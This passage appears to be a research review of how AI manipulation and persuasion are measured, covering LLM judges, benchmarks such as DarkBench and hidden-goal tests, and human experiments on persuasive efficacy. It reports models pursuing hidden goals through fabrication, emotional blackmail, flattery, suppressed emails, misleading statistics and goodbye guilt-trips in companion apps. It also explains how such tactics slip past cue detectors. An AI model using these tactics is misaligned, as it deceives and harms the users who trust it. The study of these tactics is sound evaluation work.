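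Later datasets use more natural speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduces MultiManip, which uses reality-show transcripts with several speakers. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces ReaMent, a set of 5,000 dialogues from web videos that includes hesitations and interruptions, and also describes LegalCon, which has 1,038 courtroom examples. *IMPACTeen* (2026) covers manipulation and persuasion in teenagers' communication. *What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes withholding and evasion, which are hard to find in words alone, and its dataset goes beyond text.

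All of these datasets contain conversations between people. A manipulative chatbot is more likely to sound patient and friendly than like a couple arguing in a film, so good results on these datasets may not carry over to chatbots.

### Building and checking an LLM judge

Most tests produce too many conversations for people to read, so researchers use an LLM judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how models respond when users disagree with them, shows the usual procedure:

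1. The researchers write a codebook that defines each label.
2. They put the definitions in a prompt, with a separate prompt for each kind of label. The judge receives the whole four-turn conversation and returns its answer in a fixed format.
3. An expert labels a sample of 320 responses using the same codebook.
4. The researchers compare the two sets of labels using percentage agreement, kappa and macro F1, and also check how well two people agree.

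One set of four labels describes what a model does with its claim after a challenge. For these labels, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. The researchers conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the labels. But when two people gave a response the same label, the judge chose that label only 44.9% of the time, so it seems to make errors of its own. Merging the four labels into two, one for keeping the claim and one for dropping it, raised this figure to 85.2%.

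Judges do best when the criteria are objective. *Echoing* (2025) used a judge to detect when an AI agent loses track of its assigned role, and it agreed with people 91.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.82). Manipulation is harder to rate. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same rating to only 6 of 17 conversations. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used for the eight manipulative cues was accurate on clear examples but not on difficult ones.

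As with human annotators, kappa can mislead when nearly every case has the same label. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, the judge and a human coder agreed on whether the AI used questions in 89.5% of 19 test cases, yet kappa was 0. For changing the subject, kappa was 1.00, but only one case was positive.

Persuasive strength is also harder to measure on a fine scale. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade with a given strength and asked a judge to estimate that strength. For texts by GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a scale with 100 levels, where the judge chose numbers such as 85 too often. Some of this error may come from the writing model, since a model told to persuade at strength 40 may produce text that is stronger or weaker than that. A yes-or-no label is safer whether the error comes from the judge or the writing model.

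A judge's bias towards one model is a more serious problem than random error, which largely averages out over thousands of conversations. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, used judges from three companies and found that the Gemini judge was more lenient than the others towards Gemini models when scoring favouritism towards a company's own products. It is sensible to decide in advance how accurate an automatic scorer must be. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, required one of their secondary scorers to agree with human labels at least 85% of the time, and dropped the scorer when agreement was only 76.9%.

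### Persuasion on request

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether a model will try to persuade someone when asked. Kowal and colleagues count content as an attempt if it appears aimed at shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The test covers 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions ("cake is better than pie") to conspiracy theories and serious crimes.

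The test instructs a model to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out sceptical, with a belief in the statement of at most 20 out of 100, and the two exchange messages for three rounds. After each round, a judge reads the conversation and decides whether the model's latest message is an attempt to persuade, while another program identifies refusals. The judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.66) on a sample that excluded obvious refusals.

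Every model in the 2025 test tried to persuade on harmless topics, as it should. On clearly harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about 30% of the time. GPT-4o tried on 59 of 100 such topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Its safeguards were evidently much better at stopping it from helping someone commit a crime than at stopping it from persuading someone to commit one.

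Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high setting. The prompt told the models to persuade as if their lives depended on it. Removing that instruction and a statement that the conversation was part of a research study lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75%, so the dramatic wording explains only a small part of the result.

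These figures measure compliance with a request, not manipulation. A calm, accurate argument and a threat both count as attempts. The test is most informative about topics where nobody should be persuading, such as recruitment to a terrorist group.

### Manipulation in pursuit of a goal

Yue and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on matters such as a purchase, a career or a personal problem. In one, the user is close to retirement, cannot afford any losses and does not know how to compare bank deposits with riskier investments. The model receives a "hidden KPI" (a target it must pursue without mentioning it) and a description of the user's weak points. Over four turns, it writes private reasoning about how to reach the target and then a reply that the simulated user can see.

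A GPT-4o judge then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum of 150. Six strategies, such as fabrication and faking authority, distort information. Five, such as false urgency and emotional blackmail, target emotions. The other four, such as bluffing, hide the model's aims or abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly above the other nine models. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable as those four, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

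The most common strategies were flattery and excessive empathy, outward agreement that hides other intentions, and false neutrality. The last two are partly products of the test, because a model that obeys the instruction not to mention its target will look as if it is hiding something.

The judge's instructions also push scores up. They tell it to find as many strategies as possible in each turn and not to give a zero lightly, and they let it use the private reasoning as evidence. Yue and colleagues had people score 1,680 of the conversations and adjusted for how generously each person scored. The correlation between the human and judge scores was 0.459, so the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. The large gap between the top four models and the rest is more believable than any single score.

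Changing the instructions affected models differently. Instructions to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's average score by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and by 1.03 for emotional blackmail. Instructions to push for a particular outcome raised both scores. Neither change made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

For their main results, Zaman and colleagues placed models in situations where a program, rather than an LLM judge, could check each model's actions against known facts. They varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), the incentives and how useful manipulation would be, which gave 13,590 scenarios across six environments.

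| Environment | The model's task | What counts as manipulation | Strongest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Divide 100 tokens according to how much each side says it values them | Overstating its value by more than 10% | Penalty for lying |
| Debate | Argue for a false claim before three AI jurors | Moving their average belief by at least 10 points out of 100 | The jurors' earlier beliefs |
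| Village Commons | Decide how much to give to a shared pool | Keeping tokens back | Instructions |
| Sales | Answer five factual questions about a product | False or misleading answers | Quality of the product |
| Committee | Rate four candidates, one of them an ally | Rating the ally above similar candidates | Quality of the candidates |
| Inbox Triage | Sort 20 emails under a hidden instruction to suppress a topic | Hiding important emails on that topic more than others | Instructions |

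The six models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zaman and colleagues ranked them in each of the first five environments and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. The correlation averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of environments and was negative for four of them. For example, the most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales.

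With only six models, the correlation between any two environments could easily be due to chance, but the ten correlations together make a strong common ranking unlikely. Models may still have a general tendency to manipulate that these correlations miss, because the environments measure quite different things. Debate measures success with AI jurors, which is closer to efficacy than to propensity. In Village Commons, a model that openly gives nothing gets the highest possible score, although that is selfish rather than manipulative. Only Bargaining and Sales directly count misstatements. The safer conclusion is that a low score in one environment is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

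In Inbox Triage, Claude Opus 4.7 almost never hid emails, whatever its instructions. Llama 3.3 often hid them when its instructions allowed it (a score of 0.72 on a scale where 0 means equal treatment), and sometimes even when instructed never to let the topic affect its decisions (0.20). A persuasion detector could not have found this behaviour, because archiving an email involves no manipulative wording. But a program like this one can check behaviour only when researchers know the right answer in advance, and they rarely do in a conversation about someone's career or relationship.

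### Manipulation without instructions

*DarkBench*, an earlier test, sends a model one message without telling it to persuade or giving it a goal. Its 660 prompts cover six "dark patterns", a term from software design for features that steer users against their own intentions. The researchers tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Pattern | What the judges look for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
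| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Encouraging a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its own company's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's views | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Ordinary users would probably see much lower rates, because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out each pattern. The average also includes faults other than manipulation, such as writing instructions for a crime on request, which is harmful but doesn't manipulate the person who asked.

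Chatbots already in use provide more direct evidence. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Across five apps, 37.4% of 1,000 replies contained emotional manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or making them feel neglectful. Rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and a sixth app, Flourish, had none. Two raters agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because a plea not to leave is easy to recognise. The user did nothing to invite this pressure, but the company may have given the app hidden instructions to keep people talking, so the study doesn't show whether the underlying model would do it unprompted.

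### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users let researchers test dangerous topics without exposing anyone to harm, and run the same scenario on many models. They are much less useful for testing whether manipulation works. Yue and colleagues report that the simulated user's resistance fell as manipulation scores rose (a correlation of −0.89). But they instructed the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targeted its weaknesses, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance. The correlation therefore mostly shows that the simulated user followed its instructions.

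The choice of simulated user can affect measurements of propensity. When Kowal and colleagues switched the simulated user from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the refusal rate of GPT-4o as the tested model fell from 28% to 19% on clearly harmful topics. Simulated users can also lose their assigned role, a failure that *Echoing* studies. If the simulated user starts to talk like an assistant, the conversation is no longer a valid test. The tested model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which Zaman and colleagues did not measure.

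Short simulations cannot reproduce a relationship that develops over weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers a partial alternative, with persuasive conversations between AI models and 770 people, each of whom took part four times. Its transcripts would let researchers check whether judges tested on conversations with simulated users also work on conversations with real people.

### How developers use the results

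In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A critical capability level is the point at which, without extra safeguards, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios reports in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026).

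Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs "early warning evaluations" before a new frontier model's first external release and compares the results with an alert threshold set below the critical level. A model that reaches the threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, Google decides whether safeguards such as safety training and monitoring have reduced the risk enough for release. It may also consider whether other companies already offer similar models with few safeguards. That comparison makes sense for estimating the added risk of one release, but it could let every company justify releasing a risky model by citing the others' models.

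The critical level depends on what a model can achieve, so a model that often tries to manipulate people but rarely succeeds might never reach it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the framework to a model that is more prone to attempt manipulation than its predecessors. Google saw no evidence that this made the model more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. Google's finding is therefore weak reassurance, because the test could not rule out a large increase.

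Other developers also have rules against manipulation or tests for it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Kowal and colleagues compared the outputs from their 2025 test with the published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that the outputs clearly broke those policies. The low rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that companies can enforce such policies much better.

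Improvements may not last from one release to the next. FAR.AI told Google about its results, and Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) reported in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro reversed that progress. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and earlier versions' scores or good results in a different environment are no substitute for testing the new models.

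## Whether the wording that detectors find changes minds

Google's critical level for manipulation depends on efficacy, which counting manipulative cues does not measure. To measure the efficacy of a message or conversation, researchers compare people's beliefs or behaviour with those of a control group:

effect = average outcome with the message − average outcome in the control group

### Why efficacy needs people and a control group

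Simulated users largely follow their instructions, so measuring whether wording changes minds requires people. But people can change their answers for other reasons, such as thinking again, noticing a fact they had missed or guessing what the researchers want to hear. A control group shows how often this happens without the persuasive wording.

In one investment task, 62% of people who initially preferred another fund switched to the one a chatbot promoted. But 35% of those who instead read a few cards arguing for that fund also switched, so the chatbot's advantage was 27 percentage points. Random assignment matters too, because otherwise the people who talk to the chatbot might be easier to persuade from the start.

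If a study compares people who talked to a manipulative chatbot with people who had no conversation, it measures the effect of everything the chatbot said, including its honest arguments. To isolate the effect of the manipulation, researchers need a second chatbot that makes the same case without manipulation, which is hard to arrange.

### A test with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind, measured both propensity and efficacy for one AI model. Their participants were 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each did one of these tasks:

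- **Public policy:** participants rated their support for a policy, such as high-speed rail in the UK. Later they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** they divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar local sum, between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
- **Health:** they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one of which was more effective but riskier. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

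The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants believed that they were risking or giving up real money.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. Under "explicit steering", they gave the model a goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it to use manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it a goal but did not tell it to manipulate. The control group read cards with arguments for one side, without talking to an AI.

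People who started on the opposite side counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who already agreed, or were exactly neutral, counted if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the researchers' counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two AI conditions.

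| Task | Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI with a goal and told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
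| | Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| | Strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI was clearly better than the cards at changing beliefs about policies and funds. It had less effect on behaviour, and the researchers detected none in the health task.

Telling the model to manipulate made a significant difference to only three of the twelve outcomes, but it may also have affected the other nine. The model told to manipulate did at least slightly better on all twelve, although several outcomes come from the same people and so are not independent evidence. For changing sides on a policy, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 3 percentage points to a rise of nearly 10.

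The instruction to manipulate made the most difference in the health task, though perhaps not because of the cues. Participants in that task also rated the model given this instruction as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and less repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging in general. The instruction may have partly overcome this by making the conversation livelier. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

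Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, participants in India were more likely to commit money in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. These comparisons combine all the conditions, so they may reflect general differences in how people answer or spend a bonus rather than in how easily an AI manipulates them.

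### More cues, similar results

An LLM judge checked every reply in the policy conversations for the eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model that was told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model that was only given a goal. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%.

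The researchers measured cues only in the policy task because they had checked the judge only on that subject. For 499 replies, they collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers, plus labels from experts and their own team. On the harder set described earlier, the judge's precision was 0.70 against ordinary annotators' labels, so some flagged replies are doubtful. But the same judge labelled both conditions, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

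Both models had a goal that participants did not know about, so the experiment can't show how either would compare with a chatbot that simply tries to help. Akbulut and colleagues included a helpful chatbot in a separate test with simulated users, and 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. The rates for the other two conditions in that test were 22.3% and 64.5%, so a goal alone may be enough to produce much of a model's manipulative wording. Both rates were more than twice as high as with people, which the researchers attribute to differences between how real and simulated participants behave.

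### Why correlations with success can mislead

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations with a particular cue were more successful. People were less likely to move towards the model's position, or act on it, in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. Their beliefs were more likely to change in conversations with othering or with doubt about their environment, such as distrust of the news media. These are the corrected results, as the first version of the paper contained a data filtering error.

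The researchers randomly assigned the instruction to manipulate, but the model chose when to use each cue, and its choice could depend on how the conversation was going. The results therefore don't show that guilt backfires or that othering works. Suppose the model mostly tries guilt on people who are resisting, and guilt has no effect on anyone. The numbers below are invented.

| Participants | Changed their mind after a guilt appeal | Changed their mind without one |
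|---|---|---|
| 100 open-minded people | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| 100 stubborn people | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Everyone | 11 of 60 (18%) | 59 of 140 (42%) |

Appeals to guilt seem to more than halve the model's success, but only because the model used them on stubborn people. Othering could instead look more persuasive than it is, because the model may join in when a participant complains about politicians, and that participant was already inclined to agree. Topics could also distort the correlations, since some policies invite more talk of blame and may also be easier to change minds about.

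The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so a few of these could be due to chance. Errors by the judge would also tend to hide real relationships. The regression weights in the Persuasion Index have much the same problems.

Measuring the effect of guilt requires an experiment that randomly assigns who receives a guilt appeal and keeps the rest of the message the same. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) approximates this design by comparing manipulative replies with neutral ones of similar meaning, at three levels of intensity. Its 120 participants came from academic mailing lists and online professional communities, and all had used chatbots before, so they are not typical of the public.

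### Seven techniques in true and false claims

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) tested seven of the techniques that detectors look for. It used written statements, which are easier to control than conversations. The study, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 5,121 participants in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland.

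The researchers ran a classifier on 7,240 paragraphs of climate news to see which techniques were common. They then wrote true and false statements on eight topics. One true statement was that global warming worsens wildfires by drying vegetation and soil, and its false counterpart was that government policies are the main cause of wildfires. Each statement had a plain version and versions with a technique added. To add an appeal to authority, for example, they attributed the claim to "renowned climate scientists".

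Each participant read eight statements, four true and four false. Five of the eight contained a technique and three were plain. After each statement, participants rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 6. Average agreement was 4.50 for true claims and 3.31 for false ones.

The techniques lowered agreement by 0.10 points overall, or 0.06 standard deviations, a very small effect. The difference in agreement between true and false claims was about 12 times as large. The techniques lowered agreement with true claims by 0.15 points, while the fall of 0.04 points for false claims was not statistically significant. The table gives the effect of each technique in points, calculated from the researchers' regression.

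| Technique | Effect on true claims | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| False dilemma | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Appeal to popularity | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Casting doubt | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Loaded language | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Conversation killer | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Name calling | −0.35 | −0.17 |

Appeals to authority and false dilemmas were the only techniques that clearly raised agreement with false claims. They also reduced discernment, the gap between agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones, from 1.27 points for plain statements to 1.06 with a false dilemma and 1.03 with an appeal to authority. Name calling lowered agreement with both kinds of claim, but more so with true ones, which reduced the gap to 1.09.

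The result for authority is partly about facts rather than wording. Saying that climate scientists support a true claim is usually accurate, but saying that they support a false one adds a second falsehood. Readers who trust scientists and cannot check may reasonably give the claimed support some weight.

There are several reasons not to treat these numbers as general measures of each technique:

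- Statements with techniques averaged 65 words, compared with 42 for plain ones, and participants found them harder to understand. The overall effect remained after Bruns and colleagues controlled for difficulty.
- The added phrases were often blunt. One name-calling version dismissed opponents as "wannabe-experts" and "paid lobbyists", and a skilled propagandist might insult people more cleverly.
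- The researchers did not check whether participants recognised the techniques as distinct.
- Some claims are more debatable than others. The "false" claims include one that countries cannot cut emissions enough without a significant effect on the economy, which depends on what counts as enough and as significant.

Bruns and colleagues doubt that a lack of room for agreement to rise explains much of why true claims fare worse. People may already have agreed with those claims, but only about 29% of the ratings for plain true statements were at the top of the scale.

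They also report that people with strong views about climate change, on either side, reacted more to the techniques than moderates did. The design may partly explain this, because three plain statements cannot divide evenly between true and false. Suppose a strong believer in climate change rates every true claim 6 and every false one 1, whatever the wording. If two of the three plain statements are true, they average 4.3, while the five that use the techniques average 3.0. That difference of 1.3 would look like an effect of the techniques, even though the wording did not change the ratings. A moderate who rates true claims 4 and false ones 3 would show a difference of only about 0.3.

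### Factual claims in political conversations

If manipulative wording has small or inconsistent effects, something else must explain why conversations with AI change so many minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) point to the number of factual claims. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, the newest from spring 2025. The researchers then compared participants' opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

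For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and the others described a strategy, such as telling stories. The most effective prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple prompt. Moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (asking about someone's experiences and listening before arguing) did worse than the simple prompt. Adapting arguments to what the model knew about the person added only about 0.4 points.

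GPT-4o and human fact-checkers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions. This relationship is much stronger than any Akbulut and colleagues found for manipulative cues, but it is also partly correlational. Although the prompts were assigned at random, a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or write longer replies.

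When the models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. An LLM with web search rated 81% of all the claims accurate, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) received the prompt about facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt, which implies nine or ten inaccurate ones. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so few people could have checked them.

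The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a separate analysis, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. People seem to respond to what looks like evidence, which can include false statistics.

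A cue detector could completely miss persuasion that relies on statistics, because a calm reply full of them contains none of the eight manipulative cues, whether or not the statistics are real. If they are real and relevant, a reasonable reader should change their mind. If a third of them are false, the reader may be reasoning soundly from bad information. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to count the claims and check them.

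### Hidden goals with and without tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, included a helpful chatbot, which Akbulut and colleagues' experiment with people lacked. They randomly assigned 233 people to an assistant that aimed to benefit the user, one with a hidden goal, or one with a hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics. Participants considered three imaginary situations, either financial, such as choosing a product, or emotional, such as handling a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation. The table shows how often their preference shifted to a harmful option.

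| Type of decision | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the financial decisions (35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden-goal assistant), but the gap is large in both sets of figures. The hidden goal made harmful choices much more common, and adding tactics made no detectable difference.

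Some groups had fewer than 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the tactics. The financial results are compatible with an increase of about 10 percentage points, or more after accounting for each person making several choices. In the ratings, preference for the option the AI was promoting seemed stronger with the tactics than with the helpful assistant in financial situations, but weaker in emotional ones.

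The study also had no group that made the decisions without an AI. The helpful assistant steered people towards the good option, so part of the gap may come from the other participants not getting that advice. In the financial situations, 31.7% of preferences shifted to the good option with the helpful assistant, compared with about 5% with either of the other assistants.

The third assistant's tactics also make detection harder. It tended to use pleasant ones, such as charm and making the user feel good. Guilt trips made up 2.4% of its financial replies and 5.1% of its emotional ones, and urgency was even rarer in emotional conversations. A detector looking for guilt trips or urgency would have found little of either, though the conversations often ended in a harmful choice.

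Some participants became suspicious without any detector. When Sabour and colleagues asked for general feedback on the financial conversations, signs of an ulterior motive were mentioned by 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal and 28.9% of those whose assistant also used tactics. Even so, 78.9% of the second group called the assistant helpful. In this setting, the tactics may have made manipulation easier to notice without making it more successful.

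### From experiments to everyday influence

All of these studies used paid participants, and most measured opinions or choices immediately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, most of GPT-4o's effect had disappeared a month later, but between 36% and 42% of it remained.

Outside an experiment, people have to choose to talk to a chatbot about a subject before it can persuade them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform campaigning. He also describes a study of election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences more than video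 adverts did, and much of the effect again came from relevant facts.

This argument is less reassuring for chatbots that people already consult. Someone who asks an assistant which savings account to open has given it their attention and probably some trust. The financial tasks in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues and by Sabour and colleagues resemble this situation, although neither study put participants' own savings at risk.

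### What a cue count can stand for

The number of manipulative cues in a text is not a reliable measure of how well it persuades. The policy conversations had similar results despite very different rates of manipulative wording. In the climate experiment, the same technique helped some claims and hurt others. Political conversations became more persuasive when models added factual claims, which are not on any list of manipulative cues. A low count also doesn't guarantee safety, because a polite chatbot with a hidden goal can lead people to bad decisions.

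A message can harm some people even if its average effect is close to zero. If an appeal to fear frightens 5 people in 100 into a bad decision and makes another 5 more cautious, the average doesn't change. Someone with an anxiety disorder might be among the first 5. Few experiments are large enough to find such groups, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress.

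The best argument for counting cues is that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Suppose a chatbot tells a widow that her husband would be ashamed of her for keeping her savings in the bank, and she ignores it. She has lost no money, but the chatbot has still used her grief against her instead of giving her a reason. Similarly, a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it. Akbulut and colleagues measure process and outcome separately because they regard both as sources of harm.

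Trying to manipulate someone is a fault even when the attempt leaves their reasoning intact, and a company can be expected to stop its chatbot from trying. This holds even if only successful attempts count as manipulation. But a judge can mistake a fair warning, which wrongs nobody, for an appeal to fear. A count of flagged replies can therefore support a complaint about a chatbot's conduct only after someone has checked a sample of them in context.

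Suppose a developer retrains a model and its rate of manipulative replies falls from 30% to 9%, roughly the difference between the two AI conditions in the policy task. If the labels are sound, the developer can fairly say that the model now treats its users better. But the developer would need to test the model on people before claiming to have made it much less influential. In the policy task, the model with the lower rate still changed the minds of 46% of the people who had disagreed with it.

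## Checking and designing public health messages

Health agencies can use persuasion analysis on their own drafts as well as on other people's posts. Hughes and colleagues, for example, compiled their codebook of French-language anti-vaccine rhetoric to support campaigns for Covid-19 vaccination. A detector can show which appeals a draft contains. To decide which to keep, an agency also needs evidence about their effects and must judge which are fair.

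### Small and variable effects

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses. Each combines many experiments on one choice that writers face, such as whether to tell a story. Together they cover 1,149 studies on health and other subjects, with 280,591 participants. The table gives the results for eight of these choices. A positive correlation (r) means that the first option persuaded people more on average. The range shows where the effect in a similar new study would probably fall.

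| Choice | Studies | Average r | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Presenting the advice as highly effective or less so | 24 | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| Gains from acting or losses from not acting | 165 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Story or no story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Statistics or a story as evidence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
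| Two-sided or one-sided message | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| "But you are free to choose", or no such phrase | 42 | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.35 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

An r of 0.10 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small difference. Seven of the eight ranges include zero, so the option that works better on average could easily do worse in a particular campaign. The results were hardly more predictable within particular audiences or kinds of message. These figures compare one message with another, so a small difference doesn't mean that neither message works. Two leaflets that each persuaded the same large number of parents would show no difference.

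### Fear and advice that people can act on

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger people face if they don't follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, with a total of 27,372 people, to compare fear appeals with milder messages or no message. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (d). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who received the fear appeal would be more in line with the advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear had no effect.

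Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, says in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change. That seems too high, since an effect size of d = 0.29 normally converts to odds about 1.7 times as high. Albarracín also calls the effect small and warns against treating fear as a panacea.

Fear appeals work better with advice that people can act on. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect size (d) of 0.43 when the message said that the recommended action works or that people can take it, and 0.21 when it said neither. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two statements separately in 158 comparisons. Messages that said the action works had a d of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people that they could take the action made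 no difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). This result doesn't yet justify dropping practical instructions, because experiments usually vary both statements together, and Bigsby and Albarracín found only one that varied them independently.

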